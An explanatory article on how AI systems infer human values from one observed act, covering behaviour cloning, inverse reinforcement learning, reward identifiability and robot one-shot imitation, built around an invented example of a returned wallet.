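# Learning human values from a single observed act: how an AI overgeneralises and how that is prevented

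## The task of learning a value from one act

Value learning is the branch of AI research that tries to get machines to learn what people care about, mostly by watching what they do, so that the machines can act accordingly. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes it as learning explicit specifications of values from human demonstrations. This literature uses the word "value" broadly. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) treats a value as a psychological fact about a person and lets readers substitute "desire" or "preference". Formally, a value pairs an outcome with a number for how good or bad the person would judge that outcome if they encountered it. By this definition, people can value things they have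 never thought about.

Writing the values down, the obvious alternative to learning them, tends to go badly. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) discusses Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train a simple system to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, then build a powerful machine that does whatever leads to the most recognised happiness. Such a machine would score best by manufacturing huge numbers of animatronic figures that set off the recogniser. Forbidding the figures would not fix this, because the machine would still maximise the same count by some other means. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw. Soares compares the problem to recognising cats in a video. Nobody can write out a rule for what a cat looks like, but a program can learn one from labelled examples, and value learning tries to do the same for what people care about.

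### Why there may be only one example

Examples of people acting on their values are harder to collect than pictures of cats for training an image classifier, and the learner may have just one. The observation is usually called a demonstration, meaning an act that someone performs so that the learner can learn from it. But many informative acts are choices that people make for their own reasons while the AI happens to be present. The term "observed act" covers both.

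Robotics shows most clearly how much effort it takes to collect many demonstrations. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, call data collection a significant concern because expert demonstrations can be costly or slow to obtain. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HOST*, taught a two-armed robot new tasks in the standard way. For each task, an operator steered the robot through it 50 times by remote control, and the team then trained the robot's model further on the recordings. This took roughly 4.0 to 4.9 hours per task, and the best model taught this way succeeded in 56% of its trials. *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) reports that methods that go straight from what the robot senses to how it moves often need even more demonstrations, hundreds or thousands per task.

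Researchers are therefore interested in one-shot imitation, which *POIL* (2026) describes as transferring a skill from a single demonstration to new scenes. *Annotation-Free One-Shot Imitation Learning for Multi-Step Manipulation Tasks* (2025) describes the ideal as a robot that learns from one demonstration with no further data collection, training or manual labelling. Chen and colleagues come partway to this ideal with a robot that learns a skill from one video of a person doing a task. It takes 29 seconds on average to learn the skill, and had a 62% success rate on tasks whose skills were absent from its training data.

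That result depended on much more than one video. Chen and colleagues had already trained the robot on 193,462 recorded robot runs covering 229 tasks, and on 5,847 further videos of people. Other one-shot methods need less prior training because their designers decide beforehand what matters in a demonstration. For instance, they store the movement relative to the object, so the learner ignores where the object sits on the table. Both approaches work well for skills, where people agree on what counts as success and human judges can check it. But a learner inferring a value has to find out what matters in the example.

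People often demonstrate something only once and expect the AI to have learned it, which limits the evidence further. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) notes that teaching a robot again for each new setting can be onerous for users. Many values also never show in behaviour at all. De Font-Reaulx, for example, values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had to run away from one. A person can communicate only a small part of what they care about, so the AI has to predict the rest, which De Font-Reaulx calls the value generalization problem. The problem gets worse as the AI becomes more capable, because a system that can affect almost anything has to be right about far more outcomes than one that only picks the next song.

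### States, actions, policies and rewards

Researchers usually set the problem up as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of a sequence of choices. Amin and colleagues use one for a robot that helps a person pack a bag for an art class. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, including the positions of the bag, the paintbrush and the robot's arm. An *action* is something the robot can do in that state, such as closing its gripper. The model also includes the probability that an action in a given state leads to each possible next state.

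A *policy* π is a rule that assigns an action π(s) to every state s. A *reward function* R is the formal stand-in for a value. It assigns a number R(s, a) to taking action a in state s, which measures how good that action is there. The best policy for R is the one with the highest expected total reward over all the steps of the task. A reward function and a model of how actions change the state are therefore enough to work out what to do, but it is harder to work out the reward function from observed actions.

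*Imitation learning*, in the narrow sense, means learning a policy by copying what a person did. The learner collects pairs of states and actions from the demonstrations and fits a rule that predicts the action from the state. Gammelli and colleagues call this behaviour cloning and use "imitation learning" for a wider family of methods. In their example, a robot has to cross a city quickly after seeing an expert's routes. By copying, it learns to turn right at a particular junction, but it doesn't learn what to do at a junction the expert never visited.

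*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) means inferring the reward function that would explain a person's behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Most methods repeatedly adjust the reward function, work out the policy that does best under it, and compare that policy with what the expert did. In the city, the robot might find that the expert's routes favour roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs. The approach is attractive because the robot can then look for such roads in districts the expert never entered. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

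IRL is ill-posed because many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, even when the learner has seen the expert's complete policy. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can. An AI that stocks his kitchen based on that purchase alone may choose the wrong food, because both explanations fit what he did.

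### Learning too much and too little

An AI overgeneralises when it applies what it learned from a person's example to cases where that person's values do not support it. Amin and colleagues describe a person who shows a robot how to keep a cup of coffee away from a laptop. The person means that liquids should stay away from things that water can damage, but the robot may learn "avoid laptops", which fits the demonstration just as well. That lesson is too broad, because the robot would needlessly carry a dry book the long way round a laptop. It is also too narrow, because the robot would carry the coffee straight over a phone.

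The opposite failure is to learn so narrowly that nothing carries over. A robot that has watched someone put a paintbrush in the art bag may learn "pack paintbrush" when the person meant "pack art supplies". If the class works in clay the next week, the learned reward function may give the clay an arbitrary number, because nothing in training bore on it. Generalising more broadly can also go wrong, because the robot could group the paintbrush with a dish scrubber that looks like it or a toothbrush that has a similar name. Even sensible generalisations differ in what they include. If the person meant "set aside painting supplies", the watercolours belong with the brush but the clay does not. How far the robot should generalise depends on why the person packed the brush, which it can't determine from that act alone.

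Such errors can also be hard to notice. Soares retells a parable from machine learning about a program trained to tell photographs of woods with a hidden tank from photographs of empty woods. It did very well, even on photographs that its makers had held back to test it, but then failed on new ones. The photographs with tanks had been taken on a cloudy day and the others on a sunny day, and the program had learned to judge brightness. The test missed the error because the held-back photographs had the same difference in weather. A learner that has observed only one act can't run even this kind of test, because it has no other acts to hold back.

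### The returned wallet

In an invented example, Maya finds a wallet with £200 in it. Its owner, a poor woman, is in sight, and Maya gives it back to her instead of keeping it or leaving it at a shop desk. This is the only time an AI that acts on Maya's behalf has seen her deal with someone else's money.

The state is the scene as Maya found it, with the wallet on the ground and its owner nearby. The possible actions are giving the wallet back, taking it to the desk, and keeping the money. Since the episode is a single step, a reward function explains her choice well if it scores giving the wallet back above the other two. At least three values produce that ranking.

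The first (P, for property) is that things people find should go back to their owners. Under P, Maya gave the woman the wallet because it was hers, and would have done so even if it had held only a bus ticket. The second (N, for need) is that money should go where it is most needed. The woman is poor, so £200 does more good in her hands than in Maya's. The third (G, for gratitude) is that Maya wanted thanks or a reward. Under G, she handed the wallet over in person because that was the best way to get either.

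People usually have a mixture of values. Maya may care about property and need and also enjoy being thanked. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues allow for such mixtures by giving each value its own reward function and each person a set of weights, so that the person pursues a weighted sum of the rewards. Treating P, N and G as rival explanations instead makes the arithmetic simpler and loses little, because the act fits all three values either way. It fits them all because the wallet's owner, the person who needed the money and the person likely to thank Maya happened to be the same woman.

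Now the AI finds another wallet, which belongs to a rich stranger, and a poor passer-by is near. Under P the wallet goes to the stranger, whose wealth is irrelevant. Under N the money goes to the passer-by, who needs it more. Under G the right choice is whichever brings Maya more thanks or a larger reward, regardless of ownership or need. That could well be the stranger, who can afford to be generous, but it could also be the passer-by if the stranger is likely to take the wallet back without offering thanks or a reward. Even when P and G lead to the same recipient, they differ on how to return the wallet, because an anonymous delivery fully satisfies P but has no value under G.

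Whether the AI overgeneralises therefore depends on whether Maya holds P or N, which it has not observed. If she holds P and the AI acts on N, it gives away a stranger's property in her name because of an act in which she returned someone's property. If she holds N and the AI acts on P, it fails to help someone she would have wanted to help. The AI could also learn too little, and conclude only that one returns wallets to poor women who are in sight. That rule fits every detail of what Maya did but gives no guidance about the rich stranger.

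The AI must first decide whether to copy the act or infer a value behind it. If it infers, it lists the values that would explain the act, weighs them by what Maya chose and how the AI came to see her choice, and draws on knowledge the act does not contain. Some doubt will remain, so the AI also needs a way to act while several values still fit, and a way to identify what is unclear and ask her about it. Language models that learn from such examples in training must also avoid applying a single lesson to cases nobody meant it to cover.

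## Copying the act or inferring the value behind it

The designer usually chooses between copying and inferring before the AI observes anyone, by deciding what the learning program will fit to the example. The AI copies the act if the program fits a policy, and infers the value behind it if the program fits a reward function or some other description of what the person was trying to achieve. Copying is simpler because it needs no theory of why the person acted.

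### How a copier learns, and why it drifts

Behaviour cloning, the plainest kind of copying, fits a policy to the recorded states s₁, s₂, … and actions a₁, a₂, …. The policy is usually a neural network with adjustable weights. It gives probabilities, and π(a | s) stands for the chance of taking action a in state s. Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, which means minimising

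−Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ).

At each step, the AI then looks at its current state and takes an action that the policy makes probable. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers use the same formula to train language models on expert-written answers.

Maya's example contributes only one term to this sum, so the loss is zero once the policy is certain to return the wallet in that exact scene. Two policies that do this score equally well even if one returns the rich stranger's wallet and the other pockets it. What the copier does with the stranger's wallet therefore depends on the network's design and earlier training.

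Copiers also drift from what they were shown, even with plenty of demonstrations. A small mistake leaves a robot's arm somewhere the person's arm never was. The recordings are a poor guide there, so the next action is likely to be worse. Suppose a copier errs in 1% of the states the recordings cover. If it acts for itself over 100 steps, the chance of at least one slip is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. In the worst case, where every step after the first slip also fails, it gets an average of about 37 steps wrong, compared with about one in 100 on the recordings.

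*From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* reports such drift in a real robot that had to push a part into a puzzle board and turn it past the pins inside. A policy cloned from 30 demonstrations failed all ten trials. It often turned the part before touching the board. Its camera then showed views unlike those in the recordings, and the errors compounded. Two more elaborate copying methods, which had a second camera, got the part into the board in five and six of ten trials, but neither finished the puzzle.

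A standard remedy is to let the copier act, see which states it reaches, and have the expert supply the right action for each. *OneDemo* (Qian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) notes that this typically requires continued access to the expert, which an AI that happened to see Maya once doesn't have. Her act was also a single step, so errors had no time to build up. But a copier faced with the rich stranger's wallet is immediately in a state that no example covers, as a robot is once its errors have carried it away from what it was shown.

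### Latching on to the wrong cause

A copier can also learn to respond to something that accompanied the act without causing it. The standard example is a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A driver who is braking is usually still braking a moment later, so in recordings the light predicts braking very well. A copier that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. But when it drives by itself, the light stays off until it brakes, so it may never start braking.

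De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) showed in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* that this happens easily. They added information to the state in standard simulated control tasks, which should have made the tasks easier, but the copier then needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or failed completely. They also cite driving results from Wang and colleagues, who trained one copier with the car's past positions and another without them. The first predicted held-back demonstrations better but drove much worse. As with the hidden tanks, the held-back data contained the same misleading pattern as the training data.

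The natural remedy is to find out what caused the person's action. In the car, a hazard causes the driver to brake, and the braking turns on the light. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the hazard as a hidden cause behind both. But according to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), the practical methods for this problem implicitly assume that the learner can observe the hidden cause or recover it from its observations. That assumption is plausible for a hazard in front of a camera, but much less so for Maya's reason, which no camera can record.

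A single act makes this worse because the learner hasn't seen any detail of the scene vary. If it had many examples, it could look for one in which the owner was rich, but it has nothing to compare Maya's act with.

Inferring the value doesn't remove the problem. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which the learner inferred a reward function from people's comparisons of pairs of behaviours. The learned reward functions gave weight to the wrong features even after many comparisons. An AI that infers "help the poor" from Maya's act may be making the same mistake as the car, since the woman's poverty could have been incidental.

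### What one right answer leaves open

Maya gave the wallet back in person, but she may have thought that leaving it at the shop desk would be just as good. Her act is evidence that returning it in person was right by her values, but it doesn't show that leaving it at the desk would have been wrong.

Joshi and colleagues prove that this gap can make a copier fail. In their setting, the learner sees questions, each paired with one correct answer, and must then give any correct answer to new questions, which may have many. Their smallest example has two possible answers, 0 and 1, and two candidate reward functions. Under r₀ only 0 is correct, while under r₀₁ both answers are. If r₀ is the true reward function, every demonstration shows a 0, but r₀₁ also fits these demonstrations, however many there are. A learner that only maximises the likelihood of the recorded answers may therefore answer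 0 to the questions it has seen and 1 to new ones, which makes it wrong nearly every time if nearly all the questions it meets are new.

The learner could solve this example by assuming that the expert picks evenly among the right answers, because an expert who accepted both answers would sometimes give a 1. But Joshi and colleagues construct another case in which the real expert has a favourite answer, so the same assumption leads the learner to answer wrongly almost every time.

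Their own method works directly with the candidate reward functions. Each starts with a weight of 1, and the learner gives the answer for which the candidates that accept it have the most total weight. In the small example it answers 0, which both candidates accept. After each demonstration, the learner drops every candidate that rejects the demonstrated answer and doubles the weight of any remaining candidate that rejects the answer the learner gave.

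The learner doesn't need to know when it has made a mistake. It chose the answer with the most weight behind it, so doubling never adds more weight than the learner drops, and the total never rises above its starting value n, the number of candidates. The true candidate's weight doubles with every mistake, reaching 2ᴹ after M mistakes. Since 2ᴹ can't exceed n, the learner makes at most log₂ n mistakes. With P, N and G as the candidates, it makes at most one, provided that one of them is Maya's value and she shows a right action after every case.

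This result also gives a more general reason to infer the value behind an act rather than copy the act. The guarantee for copying depends on the expert's habits belonging to a small, known family. The method above needs only a small family of ideas about what counts as right, which Joshi and colleagues show is a weaker assumption when the expert always answers correctly. For example, it is easier to say what makes a mathematical proof correct than to model how particular students write proofs.

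### How robots generalise from one demonstration

Recent robots that learn from one demonstration keep part of what the person did and discard the rest. They differ mainly in how they select what to keep. In the puzzle experiment, the designers assumed that features of the environment guide the movement. A drawer's runners, for example, set the direction it slides, and its stop determines when the movement ends. The robot therefore stores the demonstration as a sequence such as "push until something blocks the part, then turn it until it passes the pin", and discards the exact path and angles.

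Even with this assumption, one demonstration can be ambiguous. A straight movement could mean that the part was in a slot or that it was sliding across an open surface. The robot settles the question without the person's help by replaying the demonstration and pushing sideways to see whether anything resists.

After one demonstration on an orange puzzle, this robot solved that puzzle and two others with different internal shapes in all ten trials of each. A robot that replayed the demonstrated path, adjusted for the board's position, solved the orange puzzle nine times but never solved either of the others. Both robots had seen one demonstration, so the difference came from what each retained from it.

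The assumption had limits. The robot learned to turn a key in one lock and succeeded in all 20 trials, but it failed every trial with a second lock, which was taller and looked different. It succeeded in 15 of 20 trials after one human correction, and in all 20 after another. The method could not represent those differences between the locks, so a person had to correct for them.

Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, go further towards inference. Their robot tries to recover the person's intent as a short program. One program finds the utensils in a scene and has the robot put them upright in a pot, in order of size. In a new kitchen, the same program finds different utensils and the robot plans new movements.

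A vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, first proposes several candidate programs for the person's intent. A planning system then scores how sensible the person's behaviour would have been if each candidate were the real intent. It compares what the person did with other ways of reaching the same goal, so a detour counts as evidence of an extra goal only if a more direct route was available. The model then uses these scores to propose better programs. Its proposals draw on what it learned from other data as well as on the demonstration.

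The researchers tested this on four long tidying and sorting tasks with a real robot arm. After one demonstration, the system recovered the right intent in three of the four tasks. Its planned behaviour met the person's goal in 42% of new scenes after one demonstration and 57% after three, though the paper elsewhere gives 57% for one. When the researchers removed the scoring step, the system recovered none of the intents, and success after three demonstrations fell to 10%. In a simpler two-dimensional test, the system succeeded after one demonstration in 30.4% of cases with the scoring step and 18.7% without it.

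These results support inferring the reason for an act, but the success rates show how hard that is with one example. Zandonati and colleagues have the robot act on the best-scoring program alone, so in the task it misunderstood, it would carry out the wrong intent without accounting for uncertainty.

### When the choice of demonstration matters

The result can also depend on which demonstration the learner gets. Qian and colleagues tested this with OneDemo, a system that adapts one successful demonstration to new object positions. It divides the movement into stages, such as reaching for a ball and carrying it to a hoop, and ties each stage to an object. Before any learning, it shifts each stage to its object's new position and switches between stages using untrained timings.

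An experiment in a simulated basketball task compared the demonstration with the least movement against three chosen at random. A script had produced all four demonstrations, and each had succeeded in its original scene.

| Demonstration | Success before adaptation | Success after adaptation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Least movement | 67.6% | 84.4% |
| Random 1 | 3.2% | 98.0% |
| Random 2 | 97.6% | 98.8% |
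| Random 3 | 78.0% | 88.0% |

A demonstration can therefore succeed where it was recorded and be nearly useless elsewhere. Adaptation adjusted when the robot moved from one stage to the next and how far it shifted the movement in each stage. This cut the gap between the best and worst demonstrations from 94.4 percentage points to 14.4. Timing mattered more across the 15 tasks, where average success rose from 67.3% to 89.7% when the system learned only the timings, and to 92.7% when it also learned the shifts.

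To achieve this, the system needed both the demonstration and a signal after each attempt indicating whether the task had succeeded. It reached its best results after an average of about 53,700 steps of interaction with the simulated tasks. Practice like this can make up for a badly chosen demonstration only if someone can already recognise success. That is easy when the goal is to get a ball through a hoop. For the second wallet, the signal would have to indicate whether Maya approved of the outcome, which is exactly what the AI is trying to learn.

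### Learning altruism from a game

Robots mostly infer goals such as opening a lock. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, applied inverse reinforcement learning to something closer to Maya's case, people's willingness to give something up to help others. They had 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino, play a cooking game. Each player made onion soup next to another cook who had to walk further for onions. The player could pass onions across, but this took time and lost them points. The other cook was a computer program, though the players didn't know this.

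In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup and White participants 0.14. The researchers inferred a separate reward function from each group's play. The function for Latino participants assigned a higher value to the other cook having an onion, and an AI using it favoured sharing more than an AI using the other function. This difference held, without further training, in six new kitchen layouts, including some where helping took more steps than cooking.

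*Culturally-attuned AI* then describes a test in a different setting. At each step, an AI with a regular income could keep its money or donate one unit to a poorer agent. The AI with the reward function learned from Latino participants donated more often. An AI that only copied moves from the kitchen game would have had nothing to copy, because that game had no donate action. The inferred reward function could still rank the two options because it assigned value to what the other agent had.

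However, the researchers made this transfer possible by hand. They replaced "the other agent has an onion" with "the other agent has the resource", deciding in advance that onions and money were alike in the relevant way. They also added a penalty for running out of money. Because the comparison was between AI agents, it shows that the difference between the groups carried over, but not that either AI donated as much as the people it had learned from would have.

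The inferred value may also have left out part of people's reasons for helping. Participants who received help in the second round shared significantly more in the third, while those who received none shared about as much as before. Their willingness to help therefore depended partly on how the other cook had treated them, which a fixed value for the other cook having an onion can't represent. The AI also had far more evidence than a single act, since it learned group averages from many people's play.

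### Choosing, and recognising failure

Copying is better when the AI will face nearly the same situation with the same actions available, and the designer has no good list of possible aims. It preserves details of the person's conduct that the AI might discard if it misjudged their motives. Inference is better when the situation or the available actions will change, because a value can be used to rank options the person never had. But inference needs a sound assumption about what carries over, and designers supplied much of that assumption for the robots and the cooking game.

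Copying an act and inferring the value behind it fail in different ways. When copying fails, the AI usually does well on recordings held back from training but badly when it acts for itself. Its performance also collapses when the designer changes something that shouldn't matter, such as hiding the dashboard light or moving the puzzle board. Both signs are fairly easy to test for if the designer lets the AI act instead of relying on the recordings.

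A mistaken inference is harder to notice because the AI can pursue the wrong aim competently. The sign is that the AI does what the person wants where the possible values agree, and goes against their wishes where those values conflict. An AI that has inferred N when Maya holds P will return a poor owner's wallet just as she did, but it will also give away the rich stranger's money, so smoothly that its manner won't reveal the error. Designing a test that catches this requires knowing which other values would have explained what Maya did.

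## Listing the values that would explain the act

An AI that infers a value from Maya's act needs a list of the values she might have acted on. Three obvious candidates are returning property (P), helping whoever needs the money most (N) and earning thanks (G). A reward function that scores every action in every situation at zero also fits, because it makes every act optimal, including returning the wallet. But this explanation is useless, because it gives the AI no reason to do anything. Ng and Russell, who pointed out that the zero reward always fits when they introduced inverse reinforcement learning, preferred rewards under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin.

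Removing the zero reward still leaves a very long list. There are six ways to rank Maya's three options without ties, and her choice rules out only the four that don't put giving the wallet back first. It rules out nothing in scenes the AI hasn't watched. Suppose ten more wallets turn up in ten new scenes, with three possible actions each. A reward function could rank any action best in each new scene and still fit what Maya did. That makes 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations, and hardly any resemble something a person would value. People think of only three or four because they use knowledge that isn't in the act to discard the rest without noticing.

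### Three models of how values produce behaviour

The *feasible set* is the set of all reward functions that fit the observed behaviour. It depends on the behaviour model, the learner's assumption about how a person's values produce their actions. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) defines the set for three common models.

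A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, so at γ = 0.9 a reward two steps away counts for 81% of its full value. Q*(s, a) is the expected total discounted reward if the person takes action a in state s and chooses optimally from then on.

Ng and Russell assumed *optimal choice*. The person always takes an action with the highest Q*:

π(s) ∈ argmaxₐ Q*(s, a).

*Bayesian IRL* allows for mistakes. In its softmax rule, every action has some chance, and better actions have a higher one:

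π(a | s) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Q*(s, a′)).

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the best action. When β = 0 the choice is random, and when β is large the person almost always picks the best action.

*Maximum causal entropy* also allows for mistakes, but treats the person as someone who plans around them. The person's policy is the one that maximises

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( R(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(sₜ)) ) ].

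H is the entropy of the choice, which is highest when the person is equally likely to choose each action, and α sets how much it counts. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the idea with a train journey where one route is direct and another is slightly faster, but only if the traveller makes every connection. Someone who sometimes slips up may do better on the direct train, and the entropy term roughly accounts for this. The softmax rule does not, because Q* is calculated as if every choice after the current one will be perfect.

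Maya's choice had only one step, so there were no later mistakes to plan around, and the two models that allow mistakes give the same probabilities (with β = 1/α). If the AI knew that she returns wallets nine times as often as she keeps them, it could calculate that β times the gap between the two scores is ln 9, or about 2.2, but it has seen her choose only once. The softmax rule gives every action a probability above zero, so a single act can't strictly exclude any reward function. Even the zero reward gives her act a probability of one in three. The AI can only treat some reward functions as more probable than others, which takes a separate calculation.

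Lazzati and Metelli note that, for a reward function to be in the feasible set, the behaviour model has to match the person only in the states that the person reaches. They also note that the set is unbounded, so it contains reward functions with arbitrarily large values.

### What behaviour cannot reveal

More observation would help only up to a point. Suppose the AI watched Maya until it knew her complete policy, meaning the probability of each action in every state. Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which reward functions it still could not tell apart. Under both models that allow mistakes, two reward functions produce the same policy if and only if they differ by some combination of two changes. To describe these changes, they let the reward R(s, a, s′) depend on the next state s′ as well as the current state and action.

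One change moves reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average. Suppose that half of all owners say thank you, that Maya can't tell in advance who will, and that she can only hand a wallet over or keep it. Under P, she scores 1 whenever an owner gets a wallet back. Under G, she scores 2 if the owner thanks her and 0 otherwise. Handing the wallet over is worth 1 on average under both. If keeping it is worth 0.5 under both, she will behave identically, and the AI could never learn from her behaviour whether she holds P or G.

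Then the AI acts for her in a city where owners never say thank you. Under P, handing the wallet over is still worth 1, so the AI should do it. Under G, it is now worth 0, so the AI should keep the money.

The other change, *potential shaping*, moves reward between earlier and later steps:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ assigns any number at all to each state. Skalse and Abate illustrate it with three states. A person can go straight to a goal or stop somewhere on the way. Say that going straight earns 1, while the detour earns nothing at the stop and 2 at the goal. At γ = 0.9 the detour is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the person takes it. Now charge 90 for reaching the stop and raise the reward for the last leg to 102. The detour is worth −90 + 0.9 × 102, which is again 1.8, and the person behaves as before. But if the AI plans with γ = 0.89, the detour is worth 1.78 under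 the original reward and only 0.78 under the altered one. An AI that learned the altered reward would go straight to the goal.

Neither change does any harm as long as the AI stays in the environment where it watched the person, because all the remaining reward functions rank every policy in the same order. The AI learns less if it assumes the person chooses optimally. It can then work out which actions are best, but generally not how the others rank. Even to work out the best actions, it must see every action the person considers equally good, which a single choice like Maya's can't show.

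### How far apart two rewards are

To say how much this ambiguity matters, researchers need to measure how much two reward functions differ. Subtracting one set of numbers from the other works badly. Suppose one reward function scores Maya's options at 2 for giving the wallet back, 1 for the desk and 0 for keeping the money, and another scores them at 200, 100 and 0. The numbers are far apart, but both functions rank the options in the same order. Scores of 0.02, 0.01 and 0 are very close to scores of 0, 0.01 and 0.02, even though they reverse the ranking.

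Skalse and Abate compare reward functions using a family of measures called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison). A STARC measure first removes the two changes that don't affect how policies rank, then rescales what is left of each function to a standard size, and then takes the distance between them. Their standard version runs from 0, when two reward functions rank all policies alike, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders.

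For a single choice, the removal step amounts to subtracting the average score. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0 and −1, and scores of 200, 100 and 0 become 100, 0 and −100. The two sets are identical after rescaling, so the distance between them is 0. A reward function that scores giving the wallet back at 2, keeping the money at 1 and the desk at 0 is at a distance of 0.5 from both. It still fits what Maya did, but an AI that used it would keep the money whenever it couldn't reach the owner.

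STARC distance is useful because it tracks *regret*, how much worse an action or policy is than the best available one, judged by a given value. Skalse and Abate prove that a small distance guarantees low worst-case regret, and vice versa.

If the probabilities of what follows an action change even slightly in one state, the ambiguity is as large as this measure allows, because the feasible set contains reward functions at a distance of 1 from each other in the new environment. The same happens if the discount factor changes at all, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next.

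Another of their examples shows that the best action can be opposite under two reward functions that matched in an earlier environment. An agent moves around a slippery grid. When it heads right, it moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and it slips the same way in the other directions. One reward function could give 3 for a step straight right, −3 for a step straight left, and 0 for any other step. A second could give −3 for straight right and 3 for straight left, but also 3 for either diagonal towards the right and −3 for either diagonal towards the left. On the slippery grid, heading right gives an average reward of 1 under both, and heading left gives −1. Once the agent stops slipping, it should go right under the first reward function and left under the second.

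These are worst cases. The theorems show that such pairs exist in the feasible set, and an AI that considers only plausible rewards may never encounter them, as Skalse and Abate discuss. If the AI considers only reward functions that give reward for a single transition, for example, no two of them differ by potential shaping, and the result about discount factors no longer applies. But such a restriction helps only if the person's real reward function is among those the AI considers. A designer who gives the AI only P, N and G imposes a very strong restriction. It removes nearly all the ambiguity, but it misleads the AI if Maya's reason was none of the three.

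Cao and colleagues showed in 2021 that watching the person in several environments also shrinks the feasible set. For the wallets, it would be enough to see what Maya does with one she finds in the city where nobody says thank you.

### When the behaviour model is wrong

So far we have assumed that the AI knows how Maya turns her values into actions. But any behaviour model will be wrong somewhere, and how much this matters depends on the error. Skalse and Abate prove that the softmax model tolerates a wrong β, so a learner that thinks Maya more careful than she is will still rank all policies correctly. Any other kind of error can make that ranking wrong. If the learner only needs to find the best policies, it is enough that the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. A model that assumes optimal choice tolerates no error.

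In all three models, a mistake about the discount factor or the consequences of an action, however small, can put the learned reward function at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one. In the three-state example, this happens when a person discounts at 0.9 and the AI assumes 0.89.

Contrary to what these models assume, psychologists find that people often discount *hyperbolically*, giving the present so much extra weight that they keep putting off things they care about. Steinhardt and Evans simulated how this affects a learner. In their example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Working lowers her utility by 1, finishing brings her an unknown reward, and each day of delay slightly reduces that reward. Someone who chose optimally would do the work on the first day or never, but Alice does it on the last day.

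After Alice had waited six days, a learner that assumed noisy optimal choice was almost certain that she didn't care about the paper. When she finished it on the ninth day, the learner's estimate of how much she cared returned to roughly where it had started, because it could explain the sequence only as noise. Another learner, which allowed for the possibility that Alice discounted hyperbolically, never became confident that she didn't care. An AI with only one observation of Alice would be in a worse position than either, since it might see her on a day when she waited.

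Skalse and Abate report that Chan and colleagues (2021) found in experiments that a wrong behaviour model can cause large errors in the learned reward, and that these errors shrink as the model improves.

### When the person may be irrational

Allowing for procrastination worked because Steinhardt and Evans knew which bias to add. A more ambitious approach is to infer the person's biases and values together. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give a five-premise argument that no learner can do this from observation alone.

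1. A person's behaviour comes from a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. In symbols, p(R) = π.
2. Observing the person reveals at most π.
3. For every possible reward function, some planner turns it into π.
4. Some absurd pairs of planner and reward function are about as simple as any pair that produces π.
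5. The pair that people would consider reasonable is more complex than those absurd ones.

If all five are true, neither observation nor a preference for simple explanations will lead a learner to the reasonable pair.

The third premise is easy to prove, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always outputs π. Other pairs also reproduce everything Maya does, including her handling of the wallet:

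| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies about Maya |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does, mistakes included |
| Perfectly bad | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do anything else and fails every time |
| Ignores the reward | 0 everywhere | She wants nothing and acts anyway |
| Ordinary, with human biases | P | She wants people to get their property back |
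| The ordinary planner reversed | Minus P | She wants people to lose their property and is bad at arranging it |

The fourth premise matters most, because scientists usually deal with surplus explanations by choosing the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the thing. A pair that produces π can't be much simpler than π, since a short extra instruction (apply the planner to the reward) turns the pair into π. The top three pairs in the table come close to this minimum because a short program can build each of them from π. Reversing a pair adds almost no complexity, since it takes only two minus signs. A learner that prefers simple explanations therefore has no real reason to choose P over minus P.

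This proof assumes a reasonable programming language, because in a contrived one any chosen pair could have the shortest description. The fifth premise has weaker support, and Mindermann and Armstrong present it as a conjecture. They point to experiments in which the last digits of people's social security numbers, though irrelevant, affected how much they would pay for goods, with a stronger effect for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner has to include the size of every such bias. People from different cultures also disagree about what counts as a bias, and people sometimes change their own minds about it, so a description of the behaviour alone may not settle those details.

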